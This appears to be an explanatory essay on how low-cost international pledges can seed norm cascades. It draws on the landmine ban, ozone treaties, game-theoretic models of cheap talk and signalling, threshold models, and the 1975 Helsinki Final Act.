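# Low-cost commitments as seeds of norm cascades in international relations

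## How international norms spread and what makes a commitment cheap

In international relations, a norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, usually a state. Governments follow some norms because a treaty obliges them to and a court can rule against them. But many norms began with a public promise that required little or no change of conduct from the governments that made it. Such a promise is called a low-cost commitment, or cheap pledge. Sceptics regard these pledges as mere words. Others think that as governments imitate and press one another, the pledges can come to constrain what governments do.

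The ozone treaties show why it is hard to tell whether a weak commitment leads to a stronger one. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was binding, but it consisted mostly of general exhortation and had no independent body behind it. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, with precise and elaborate rules on the substances that destroy ozone, and they later added a procedure for dealing with states that did not comply. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives this as a case of an agreement that hardened. It also gives cases that did not harden. The rules on whaling kept about the same legal force for decades, and the rules on exchange rates lost much of theirs when currencies began to float. Even for ozone, the order of events doesn't show whether the weak convention helped to produce the strong protocol or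 whether the same governments were ready to write the protocol anyway.

### From persuasion to habit

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is the best-known account of how norms grow. It divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argues that different people, with different motives, drive each stage.

New norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, the people, organisations or states that campaign for them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war. Much of this work consists of finding the right way to describe an issue. Campaigners against female genital mutilation gained little support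 while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many people approve of male circumcision. They gained more support once they called it "mutilation" and described it as violence against women.

Campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they have to persuade it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that in most cases they also need to get the norm written into international rules before it can spread widely, since a written rule defines what counts as a violation. A cheap pledge helps because it gives them a written text.

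If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which other governments adopt it without pressure from their own citizens. The rapid spread that follows is the norm cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink reject "contagion" as a word for it, because the spread takes effort: governments, international organisations and campaign networks praise those who conform, censure those who do not, and sometimes add sanctions or rewards. They list three reasons why a reluctant government gives way:

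- Legitimation. A government wants approval abroad partly because its own citizens judge it by what other countries say about it, and a government that loses legitimacy at home may lose power.
- Conformity. Governments want to show that they belong to the group, as people do.
- Esteem. Leaders want others to think well of them, and want to think well of themselves. Campaigners exploit this by pointing to the gap between a leader's words and actions.

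The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychological research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that it is difficult to apply to states. A government can also satisfy all three motives, at least for a while, just by signing a pledge. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect a rush of signatures but a weaker one to expect a change in conduct.

Internalisation comes last, when people take the norm for granted. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote or whether armies may shoot medics. Professional training and repetition help to fix norms in this way. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that joint procedures, such as the confidence-building measures that diplomats arrange between rival armies, may also produce trust and shared standards that nobody planned, which would favour modest agreements. But they say that a norm need not get this far,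 and that many never reach the tipping point.

### When a norm tips

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively offer two hypotheses about when a norm tips. The first is that tipping rarely happens before about one third of the world's states have adopted the norm. The second is that it matters which states adopt it, because the norm's purpose is compromised without certain critical states. For a ban on landmines, the critical states are those that make or use mines. A state may also count for more because of its moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela when it backed the landmine ban.

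Finnemore and Sikkink's main evidence is women's suffrage. Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, raising the pace from one country every four years to more than two a year. The 1930 threshold comes from *Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan 1997), which studied 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. Finnemore and Sikkink report from that research that no country gave women the vote before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but that countries did so afterwards without such pressure.

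The norm against landmines spread far faster. By May 1997, sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban on antipersonnel mines. In the middle of that year, France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it too. In December, Finnemore and Sikkink write, 124 states "ratified" the treaty in Ottawa.

The Ottawa landmine treaty opened for signature in December 1997. Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* records 122 signatures, in addition to those of the Holy See and two Pacific island dependencies, and names Canada, Ireland and Mauritius as the three states that had ratified it. The UN disarmament office's *Joining the Mine Ban Convention* also counts 122 signatures at Ottawa, and 133 by 1 March 1999, when the treaty came into force.

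The slip matters because a signature only announces that a government means to join a treaty, while ratification binds it. The cascade in December 1997 was of signatures, the less demanding step. The treaty needed forty ratifications and a six-month wait before it entered into force in 1999, so the fortieth state must have ratified around September 1998. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful sign that a norm has reached critical mass. By that measure, the landmine norm reached critical mass more than a year after the cascade that critical mass was supposed to set off.

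### Weak points in the theory

The largest gap in Finnemore and Sikkink's argument, which they acknowledge, is that scholars "have not yet provided a theoretical account for why norm tipping occurs" and cannot predict when it will. Their figure of one third of states comes from past cases. Any norm that nearly every state adopts must pass one third on the way, and an observer who knows the outcome can usually find a point where the rate of adoption changed. Threshold models, in which each government waits until a certain number of others have acted, offer one possible mechanism, but the 1998 article does not contain one.

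The history of women's suffrage is also less tidy than the two totals suggest. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan describe a shift "throughout the twentieth century", with national influences declining and international ones growing, which sounds more like a gradual change than a sudden one. Some of the later adopters did not exist as independent states in 1930, and a new state writing its first constitution can easily include women. The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele explains suffrage without a cascade. In a plurality of cases, she argues, women gained the vote gradually, and reform depended on politicians who faced real competition and believed that women would, on average, support their party. The suffrage movement mattered because it gave those politicians information and a network they could later mobilise. Her argument leaves room for foreign influence, especially on countries that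 moved late and all at once, but it means that a run of similar reforms, taken alone, is poor evidence that governments were copying one another.

The cases are also mostly successes, such as suffrage, the Red Cross and the landmine ban. The one clear failure that Finnemore and Sikkink discuss is the international temperance campaign, which never reached a tipping point even though many of its organisers had also campaigned against slavery and for women's votes. They argue that norms spread more easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality. This may be right, but scholars developed the explanation after seeing which campaigns won. A theory of low-cost pledges needs to examine those that failed to spread as closely as those that succeeded.

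More generally, critics of stage models object that a "life cycle" treats a norm as fixed while more and more states accept it. E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* describes continuing disagreement among scholars about what norms are and who makes, adopts and competes against them. Norms also change in use. The OSCE, a European security organisation, gave its High Commissioner on National Minorities a mandate only to prevent conflict, but according to Abbott and colleagues, the commissioner went on to promote legal standards that the mandate did not mention. Norms can also lose ground after a successful cascade, and the three-stage model has no stage for this.

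The landmine ban, the model's quickest success, is now the clearest example of this. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). They were the first states to do so. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and that Finland plans to start making a million of them in 2028. Ukraine is still a member, but in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it fights Russia, and it has made and used new mines. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine is in breach.

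All five departing states cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and attended the 1997 signing in Ottawa as an observer, alongside China and the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink noted at the time that the United States had refused and that "the norm cascaded nevertheless". They were right about the number of adopters. But they defined a critical state as one without which a norm's purpose is compromised, and by that definition the refusal of the largest military powers had compromised the purpose of the ban from the start. This was hard to see from the number of members for more than twenty-five years.

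The norm seems to have survived. The treaty still binds 162 states, including Lebanon, which joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict, after citing its security situation as an obstacle since the early 2000s (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Finnemore and Sikkink propose that a norm exists where governments feel they must justify departing from it. In the 1990s American officials kept explaining why they still needed mines in Korea, which they would not have had to do if no one had questioned the mines. Ukraine's choice of the word "suspend", and the care with which the other governments pleaded an exceptional threat, suggest that the norm survives even among those who are breaking or leaving it. This does not show that the norm restrains them.

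### Three costs of a promise

The landmine case also shows that "cheap" is imprecise. A pledge can cost a government something in three ways, and it can cost little in one way but a lot in another.

A commitment is easier to make when it requires little immediate change in conduct. States that join the Mine Ban Treaty must destroy their stockpiled mines, so joining is harder for a state with large stocks than for one with none. Lebanon declared in 2009 that it had never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and its clearance teams were already removing thousands of them a year, so membership required fairly little new behaviour.

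Another cost is the loss of options later. It probably kept Lebanon out for two decades, and it drove the five European states out. This cost depends on events that governments do not control. A renunciation that seemed nearly costless in a quiet decade became costly once Russia invaded Ukraine. Governments know this, so they write exits into their agreements. Most arms control treaties copy a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which lets a party withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

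The last is the cost of being caught breaking the promise. It depends on whether others can detect a breach, whether they are looking for one, and what they can do about it. A government that has promised only to "endeavour" to do something can hardly incur this cost. Ukraine now faces some of it, as the organisations that campaigned for the ban are criticising it.

A pledge counts as cheap here if the first of these costs is close to zero when the pledge is made. The interesting cases are those in which one of the other two costs starts small and then rises.

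### Legalisation as a measure of how binding a promise is

Abbott and colleagues offer a way to measure part of this, which they call legalisation. It has three properties, each a matter of degree. Obligation is how far a commitment is legally binding. Precision is how unambiguously it states what a government must or must not do. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or inspectorates, have to interpret and apply it. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least. They rate some familiar agreements as follows, with each property rounded to high or low except where they say "moderate".

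| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21 on environment and development, 1992 | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
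| Balance of power between states | Low | Low | Low |

Each property mainly affects the consequences of being caught breaking a commitment. If a state breaks a legal obligation, the states it has injured can demand reparation and may take proportionate countermeasures. If it breaks a non-binding promise, those states can only complain and apply political pressure. Precision makes a breach harder to excuse. This matters more in international law than in domestic law, because in most areas no court has the final say and governments interpret the rules that apply to them. Delegation gives the task of interpretation to a third party.

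Legalisation describes the form of a promise, but not how demanding it is or whether anyone keeps it. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. A more precise rule also does not always constrain more. For example, drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour will slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for one that sets a limit of 55.

Governments often choose the weaker forms deliberately. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that soft commitments have advantages of their own and that states, firms and activists often prefer them. Where governments disagree about a norm or guard their autonomy, a soft text may be the only one they will accept. Abbott and colleagues write that non-binding declarations can still shape what states do and what they expect of others, and so lead to customary law or harder agreements.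 The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and a later covenant on civil and political rights turned much of it into binding law. But they take no position on whether legalisation tends to increase over time, and they say more research is needed on whether being binding makes much difference in practice when no third party enforces the rule. Their best evidence that it does is indirect, namely that governments take great care over whether a text is binding.

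### Five questions for any case

Taken together, the life cycle, its weak points and the three costs yield five questions to ask of any cheap pledge.

1. What did governments promise, and at what cost? The answer should keep the three costs apart, and should distinguish a signature from a ratification.

2. Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them? A third of the world's states may be enough to start a cascade. If the states whose conduct the norm is meant to change stay outside, a long list of members can mislead.

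3. Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive? The Red Cross did not disband after the first Geneva Convention. It taught soldiers the new rules, collected reports of violations and published them. The campaign against landmines has issued twenty-eight annual reports on who is using them. Without work of this kind critics have little to quote when they try to hold a government to its word, a form of pressure known as entrapment.

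4. Did later steps become costlier and more binding? Legalisation gives the scale for the second half of this question. A series of declarations that repeat one another at the same level is a different result from the move between 1985 and 1987 on ozone.

5. Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway? This is the hardest to answer, because the states that join a treaty are often those that already behave as it requires. To credit the treaty with their good behaviour is a selection effect. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, on the figures in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Neither country belongs to the treaty. That could mean that membership restrains armies, or that governments which expect to use mines do not join,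 and the casualty figures cannot tell the two apart.

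## What a nearly costless promise can change: three models

A list of members cannot show whether a promise restrained anyone. To know what other evidence to look for, one needs an account of how a nearly costless promise could change behaviour. The promise might give other governments information about the government that makes it, make signing more attractive to others, or begin a series of exchanges in which governments learn to trust one another. Each idea has its own models, and in each the promise has no effect under some conditions.

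### When free words carry information

Suppose a government promises never to be the first to use a certain weapon. A sincere government would make this promise, but so would one that plans to use the weapon first, because it gains if its rivals relax. The promise therefore doesn't help rivals tell which kind of government they face. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, meaning that a government loses nothing by making or breaking it.

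Cheap talk can still convey information when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that must assign a new employee, Sally, to a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she claims high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm ignores her.

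Farrell and Rabin use two tests for promises about future conduct. A promise is self-signalling if its maker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the maker a reason to keep it. If someone who wants company at dinner says "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", the statement passes both tests.

A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma gives no one a reason to believe it or to keep it. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each earn 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, the slacker earns 8 and the worker 5. Each partner therefore earns more by slacking, whatever the other does. States that prefer to arm whatever their rivals do are in the same position.

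It is less clear whether a promise helps in the stag hunt. Two hunters earn 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both catch rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting the stag gets nothing and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who is believed does best by keeping her word. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants her partner to chase the stag, which earns her 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing here. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk would help a good deal.

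Experimental evidence supports their suspicion. *Communication in coordination games* reports that in games where one option was less risky, as hunting rabbits is here, players always reached the better outcome when both could send a non-binding message, but not always when only one could. That favours joint declarations over unilateral ones. In another type of game, however, one-way messages helped, and two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. Governments also often disagree about whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

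Most diplomacy mixes common and opposed interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) analyses this case and shows that a sender who wants to exaggerate somewhat can still convey something true, provided the message is vague. A standard textbook version of the model can be applied to disarmament. Suppose a government's readiness to disarm lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the government always wants others to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. An exact number would not be credible, because the government would inflate it, but the government can credibly report whether its readiness is above or below 0.3. Listeners who hear "below" assume the average of that range, 0.15, and listeners who hear "above" assume 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those two figures, so it has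 no reason to prefer either report. Governments below 0.3 prefer "below", because "above" would exaggerate too much, and governments above 0.3 prefer "above". If the government wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even this two-way report is no longer credible.

So vague language in a declaration may be the most that governments can honestly convey, given how far their interests diverge. A precise promise that nothing backs may be less believable than a vague one, which conflicts with the usual advice to make commitments precise. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, vagueness doesn't help either. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that every equilibrium of such a game leaves the players no better off than meaningless babble would.

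### Putting a price on breaking one's word

To convince a rival with opposed interests, a government has to send a costly signal, one that an insincere government would be unwilling to copy. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader can sink costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through. The penalty Fearon had in mind is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down.

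In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. He pointed out that real leaders sometimes bluff, which the model does not explain.

Later work added two more kinds of cost. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper from the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out all four.

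| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls due if the government breaks its word | Public promise before an audience that will punish a breach |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the government recovers some of it by keeping its word | Assets in escrow, forfeited after a breach |

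A low-cost pledge involves almost no sunk cost, so it can be credible between rivals only by tying the government's hands. In practice, that depends on whether anyone punishes a government that breaks its word.

Historical cases are poor evidence of whether leaders are punished for breaking promises, because leaders who expect punishment will avoid it. The most binding promises should therefore leave the fewest examples of leaders being punished for a breach. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments inside opinion surveys. He described one of them in detail in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009). A random sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to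 use force and then did nothing. In both versions, the invader ended up in control. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, against 33 per cent of those whose president had stayed out. The 16-point gap (with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 22) is the extra disapproval caused by making a threat and not carrying it out.

Politicians seem to expect voters to disapprove of empty threats. In 2006 Tomz and three students gave a similar scenario to 47 British members of parliament. Of those who read that the prime minister had made an empty threat, 59 per cent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The sample is small, so the interval around that 44-point difference is wide, from 19 to 66 points. The members were less sure that democracy matters.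 When asked which kind of leader was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46 per cent chose the democrat and 32 per cent the dictator. Some reasoned that a dictator depends on looking strong and has nobody to share the blame with.

The other side also has to see that a leader's hands are tied. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* reports an experiment that put 1,404 Americans in the position of the threatened country. They perceived that a foreign leader would face consequences for backing down, and that these would be about as severe for a dictator as for a democrat.

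These results apply only partly to promises of restraint. The president in Tomz's study threatened to act and then did not, whereas a government that breaks a promise of restraint does something it said it would not do, such as building a weapon, and its voters may well approve. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States appeared to benefit. They also cite survey evidence, however, that audience costs can make assurances credible. Climate policy offers a closer parallel, since governments there promise to stop doing something profitable. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, argue that public distaste for backing down deters governments from abandoning emissions targets, partly because targets give voters a benchmark they can easily understand. If they are right, a clear standard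 and an attentive public matter more than a court in making a low-cost pledge hold.

### How one signature can bring another

A promise that reveals nothing about its maker may still change what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic account of how this happens in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds differ in only one person's threshold, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful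 citizens with one troublemaker.

Treaty signatures can behave in the same way. In an invented example, ten states are numbered 0 to 9. State *k* gains *k* from signing a text, plus 1 for each other state that has already signed, and it signs if the total reaches the cost of signing. At a cost of 9, state 9 signs at once. State 8 now gains 8 + 1 = 9 and signs too, and the rest follow in turn down to state 0, which gains nothing from the text itself but 9 from the other nine signatures. At a cost of 10, state 9 falls one short, so no state signs.

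As in Granovetter's model, a small change in one state's preferences can also change the result. If state 7 valued the text at 6 instead of 7, then at a cost of 9 the cascade would stop after two signatures. The number of signatories therefore doesn't show how much governments care.

This explains how an easy text can gather signatures, but the larger question is whether those signatures help bring about a more demanding text. Suppose that all ten states have signed the easy text, and that each signature on it by another state adds an amount *r*, the carry-over, to a state's gain from signing the demanding one. State *k* now gains *k* + 9*r*, plus 1 for each state that has already signed the demanding text. The keenest state signs first if 9 + 9*r* reaches the cost, and the rest then follow as before. At a cost of 10, *r* must be at least 1/9. At a cost of 18, it must be at least 1, so an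 old signature on the easy text must add as much to a state's gain as a new signature on the demanding one.

We cannot infer *r* from the number of low-cost signatures. If *r* is zero, even 190 signatures would add nothing to the next negotiation. It could also be negative, if a weak declaration lets governments say that they have dealt with the problem. Suppose a text costing 9 would win all ten signatures if it were offered alone. If states first sign the text costing 5 and *r* is −0.1, state 9 gains only 8.1 from the better text, less than its cost, and nobody signs it. In practice, the carry-over will also differ from state to state, and it matters most for the critical states, which have the most to give up.

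Research on climate change offers some evidence on carry-over. Tingley (2019) reports survey experiments on the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own non-binding goals for emissions. Americans supported emissions controls much more in scenarios where their government had joined than where it had not, and the effect was largest for policies that imposed intermediate costs on the public. This suggests that carry-over among citizens can be positive, and that it may help more with a moderate next step than with a very large one. But survey respondents give up very little by saying they support a policy. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2024) found no such benefit in an economic experiment where participants had to make the reductions. Neither result is about weapons or governments, so *r* in those fields has to be estimated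 from the cases themselves.

### Tipping in the laboratory

Threshold models fit behavior well in controlled settings. Damon Centola and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. Group members met in changing pairs, saw a picture of a face, and earned money if both gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who insisted on a different one. The old name usually survived when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, but at or above that share, most of the group switched.

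James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler tested a harder case in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021). Their participants lost money by acting differently from others, while the benefits of a new norm gradually grew. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96 per cent of instances. Many groups kept the old norm even after it had become harmful, because nobody wanted to move early. Most of these groups abandoned it once the researchers gave them a common understanding of the benefits of change.

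That last finding suggests that if governments privately want a new norm but each is waiting for the others, a public statement that requires no sacrifice may be enough to let them identify one another. As in the stag hunt, the promise works because the parties mostly want the same thing.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to states, or to treat the one-quarter threshold in Centola's experiment as support for the idea that norms tip at one third of states. His participants didn't care which name won, were equals, and could switch freely in the next round. States have interests in the outcome, and one nuclear power can matter more than fifty countries without a reactor. States are also few, they know each other's histories, and their ministries and parliaments share in decisions. Finally, participants complied with the new convention simply by using the new name, whereas a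 government can sign a text and carry on as before.

### Low costs and small groups

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models compliance more directly. It examines when researchers would follow voluntary ethical guidelines on artificial intelligence, given that each would save time or money by ignoring them. The model divides a population of 100 into groups. Every member starts with the same endowment, and cooperators give up a fraction of it. If enough members of a group cooperate, the group is safe. Otherwise, everyone in it risks losing some or all of the endowment. Members then tend to copy whoever is doing better.

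Within any group, a free-rider does better than a cooperator by exactly the cost of cooperating. Cooperation can spread only because one more cooperator sometimes tips the group over its threshold. How often that happens depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose that groups need half their members to cooperate and that only one person in ten does so at the start. The chance that a given member's choice decides the outcome is about 24 per cent in a group of four, but about 1 in 31,000 in a group of twenty. In the group of twenty, even a cost of 1 per cent of the endowment is not worth paying, however bad the consequences of failure.

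LaCroix and Mohseni therefore favour low costs, which help a group reach a critical mass, along with small groups, voluntary membership and modest first proposals that sponsors can strengthen later. They also advise against combining many demands in one document. They stress that a low cost alone does not guarantee success, and their results depend on how great people believe the danger is.

LaCroix and Mohseni's model supports easily made commitments less than it first appears to. Because it assumes that those who say they will cooperate do, it supports making compliance easy. Most declarations are easy to sign but leave compliance as burdensome as before. LaCroix and Mohseni acknowledge this gap in a footnote, noting that signals that are easy to send can be uninformative or dishonest. Their preference for small groups also conflicts with the usual aim of a declaration, which is to collect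 as many signatures as possible.

### Starting small

Even if a single promise reveals little, a series of kept promises may reveal more. The economist Joel Watson developed this idea in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and a companion paper in 2002. In his model, two partners each know whether they themselves mean to cooperate, but not whether the other does. If they begin with low stakes and raise them gradually, a dishonest partner has chances to cheat while cheating does little harm. Watson showed that two honest partners who start small enough can build a lasting relationship this way, even if each strongly suspects the other at first.

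In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is honest. In any exchange, it gains the amount at stake if the rival keeps its word and loses twice that amount if the rival cheats. An immediate exchange with 10 at stake is worth 4 − 12 = −8 on average, so the government refuses. It could instead try an exchange with 1 at stake and continue only if the rival behaves. If dishonest rivals cheat straight away, the government loses 0.8 on average in the trial, but it can then safely gain 10 in the 40 per cent of cases where the rival is honest. The whole plan is worth −0.8 + 4 = 3.2. But if a dishonest rival behaves well in the trial and cheats when 10 is at stake, the government learns nothing from the trial, and the plan is worth 1 − 8 = −7. The stakes must therefore rise slowly enough that a dishonest rival prefers a small gain now to waiting for a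 larger one.

Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to great powers in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A state that others distrust can reassure them with concessions that an aggressive state would find too risky to make. He interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's policies this way, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and the unilateral troop cuts announced in 1988. Each step exposed the Soviet Union to some danger if the West meant it harm, and Western governments gradually changed their minds about Soviet intentions.

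In these models, the first step must be small but still require some sacrifice. If a dishonest government can keep a pledge without giving anything up, it has no reason to cheat, and others can't learn whether to trust it. A pledge that requires almost no sacrifice can start such a sequence only if something later tests it, such as an inspection or a crisis in which keeping the promise would hurt the government.

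Waiting is especially attractive when the final prize is enormous. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case, in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival and must convince rivals in advance that it would not use that power, so that they do not attack first. In their analysis, sunk costs fail to convince rivals because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would make the same sacrifices and then wait. Reputation may fail too, since a dominant state might no longer care what others think of it. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem: governments change, so rivals can infer little from even an honest promise about the intentions of whoever holds power later.

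Both problems apply in milder form to any long sequence of commitments. Good behaviour when the stakes are low is weak evidence of how a government will behave when they are high, and the government that completes a sequence may not be the one that began it. Patell and Guest consider remedies such as placing assets in escrow or building AI systems that cannot be used against other countries, though they think the latter would be very hard to achieve or verify. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the United States would exploit it. A modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack. They also see some value in continuing diplomacy, because repeated assurances give fresh evidence about a government's current aims and provide a setting for negotiating costlier steps.

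### The case against counting compliance

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance often means an agreement required little change. They were replying to the observation that most states keep most of their agreements, usually without any threat of punishment, which a believer in gradual progress can cite as support. They measured an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty limits a country to 100 missiles and the country had planned to build 90, it will comply perfectly without changing its plans.

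The more an agreement requires of states, the more they can gain by cheating, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The argument therefore also implies that a series of agreements that becomes more demanding while its enforcement stays weak should run into trouble once compliance becomes burdensome. On this view, the easy early stages are very weak evidence of what will happen later.

Downs and his colleagues were right that a compliance rate means little by itself, and it means even less because states already inclined to comply are more likely to join treaties. But depth is hard to measure, since nobody can observe what states would have done otherwise. It can also change after signature, as it did for the landmine ban once Russia invaded Ukraine. The best available test of whether a promise constrains governments is how they act when the agreement deepens in this way.

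### What the models predict for cheap pledges

If pledges work by signalling, an undemanding one should change conduct mainly where governments already want much the same thing and need to coordinate, or where an audience will punish a breach. Between rivals with no such audience, it should change nothing. Where the audience exists, there should be evidence of it, such as leaders explaining themselves at length before departing from a pledge. A government that refuses to sign a supposedly undemanding promise probably expects it to become burdensome, so others learn more from that refusal than from the signatures of governments with nothing to lose.

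The threshold model predicts that signatures will come in bursts, and that small differences in who signs early will have large effects. It makes no general prediction about whether a stronger text will follow, because that depends on the carry-over. If the carry-over is large, governments that signed the weak text should later accept a more demanding one they had previously resisted, and cite the earlier signatures as a reason. If it is close to zero, the list of signatories will grow while the demands stay the same.

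If governments are building trust gradually, the record should look different. Each promise should require a little more than the last, and others should be able to check whether it was kept. New promises should follow only after governments have kept the previous ones, and a breach should halt the sequence. Governments that keep adding promises without checking the old ones are not building trust in Watson's sense.

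Downs, Rocke and Barsoom predict that governments will keep undemanding pledges while doing so is easy and abandon them when it becomes hard, unless someone can enforce them. All of these models have to outperform that prediction. The strongest evidence against it would be a government that kept an unenforced promise when it would have gained by breaking it.

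## The Helsinki Final Act of 1975

On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 35 countries met in Helsinki to sign the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Leonid Brezhnev signed for the Soviet Union and Gerald Ford for the United States. Canada and every European state except Albania and Andorra also signed. The communist governments among them promised to respect human rights while they were imprisoning their critics. By the end of 1989 most of those governments had lost power, and historians still disagree about how much the promise contributed.

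### The bargain

Soviet leaders wanted the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe because no general peace treaty had settled Europe's borders after the Second World War. They hoped that a signed text would confirm those borders, and with them Soviet control of eastern Europe. They got much of what they wanted. The conference's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) opens with ten principles, and in Principle III the signatories agreed to regard all one another's frontiers as inviolable. But Principle I allows frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement, which mattered to West Germans who hoped for reunification.

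Western governments asked for commitments on human rights in return. In Principle VII the signatories promised to respect "freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief". A separate chapter on contacts between ordinary people covered family reunification, marriages between citizens of different states, travel, access to printed and broadcast information, and working conditions for journalists. According to a briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, this chapter reached the agenda only because the United States, its allies and the neutral states pushed for it.

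The communist governments thought Principle VI protected them, because it forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs and they could describe any complaint about their prisoners as intervention. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of the book *The Helsinki Effect*, calls non-intervention and respect for human rights apparently contradictory principles. The drafters did not resolve this apparent conflict. They wrote only that all ten principles applied equally and that each should be interpreted in light of the others.

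The Final Act's legal form made it even easier to sign. It was not a treaty, and the signatories asked Finland to tell the United Nations that the text was not eligible for registration as one. Abbott and colleagues found the text highly precise, but that description fits the pages on military exercises better than Principle VII.

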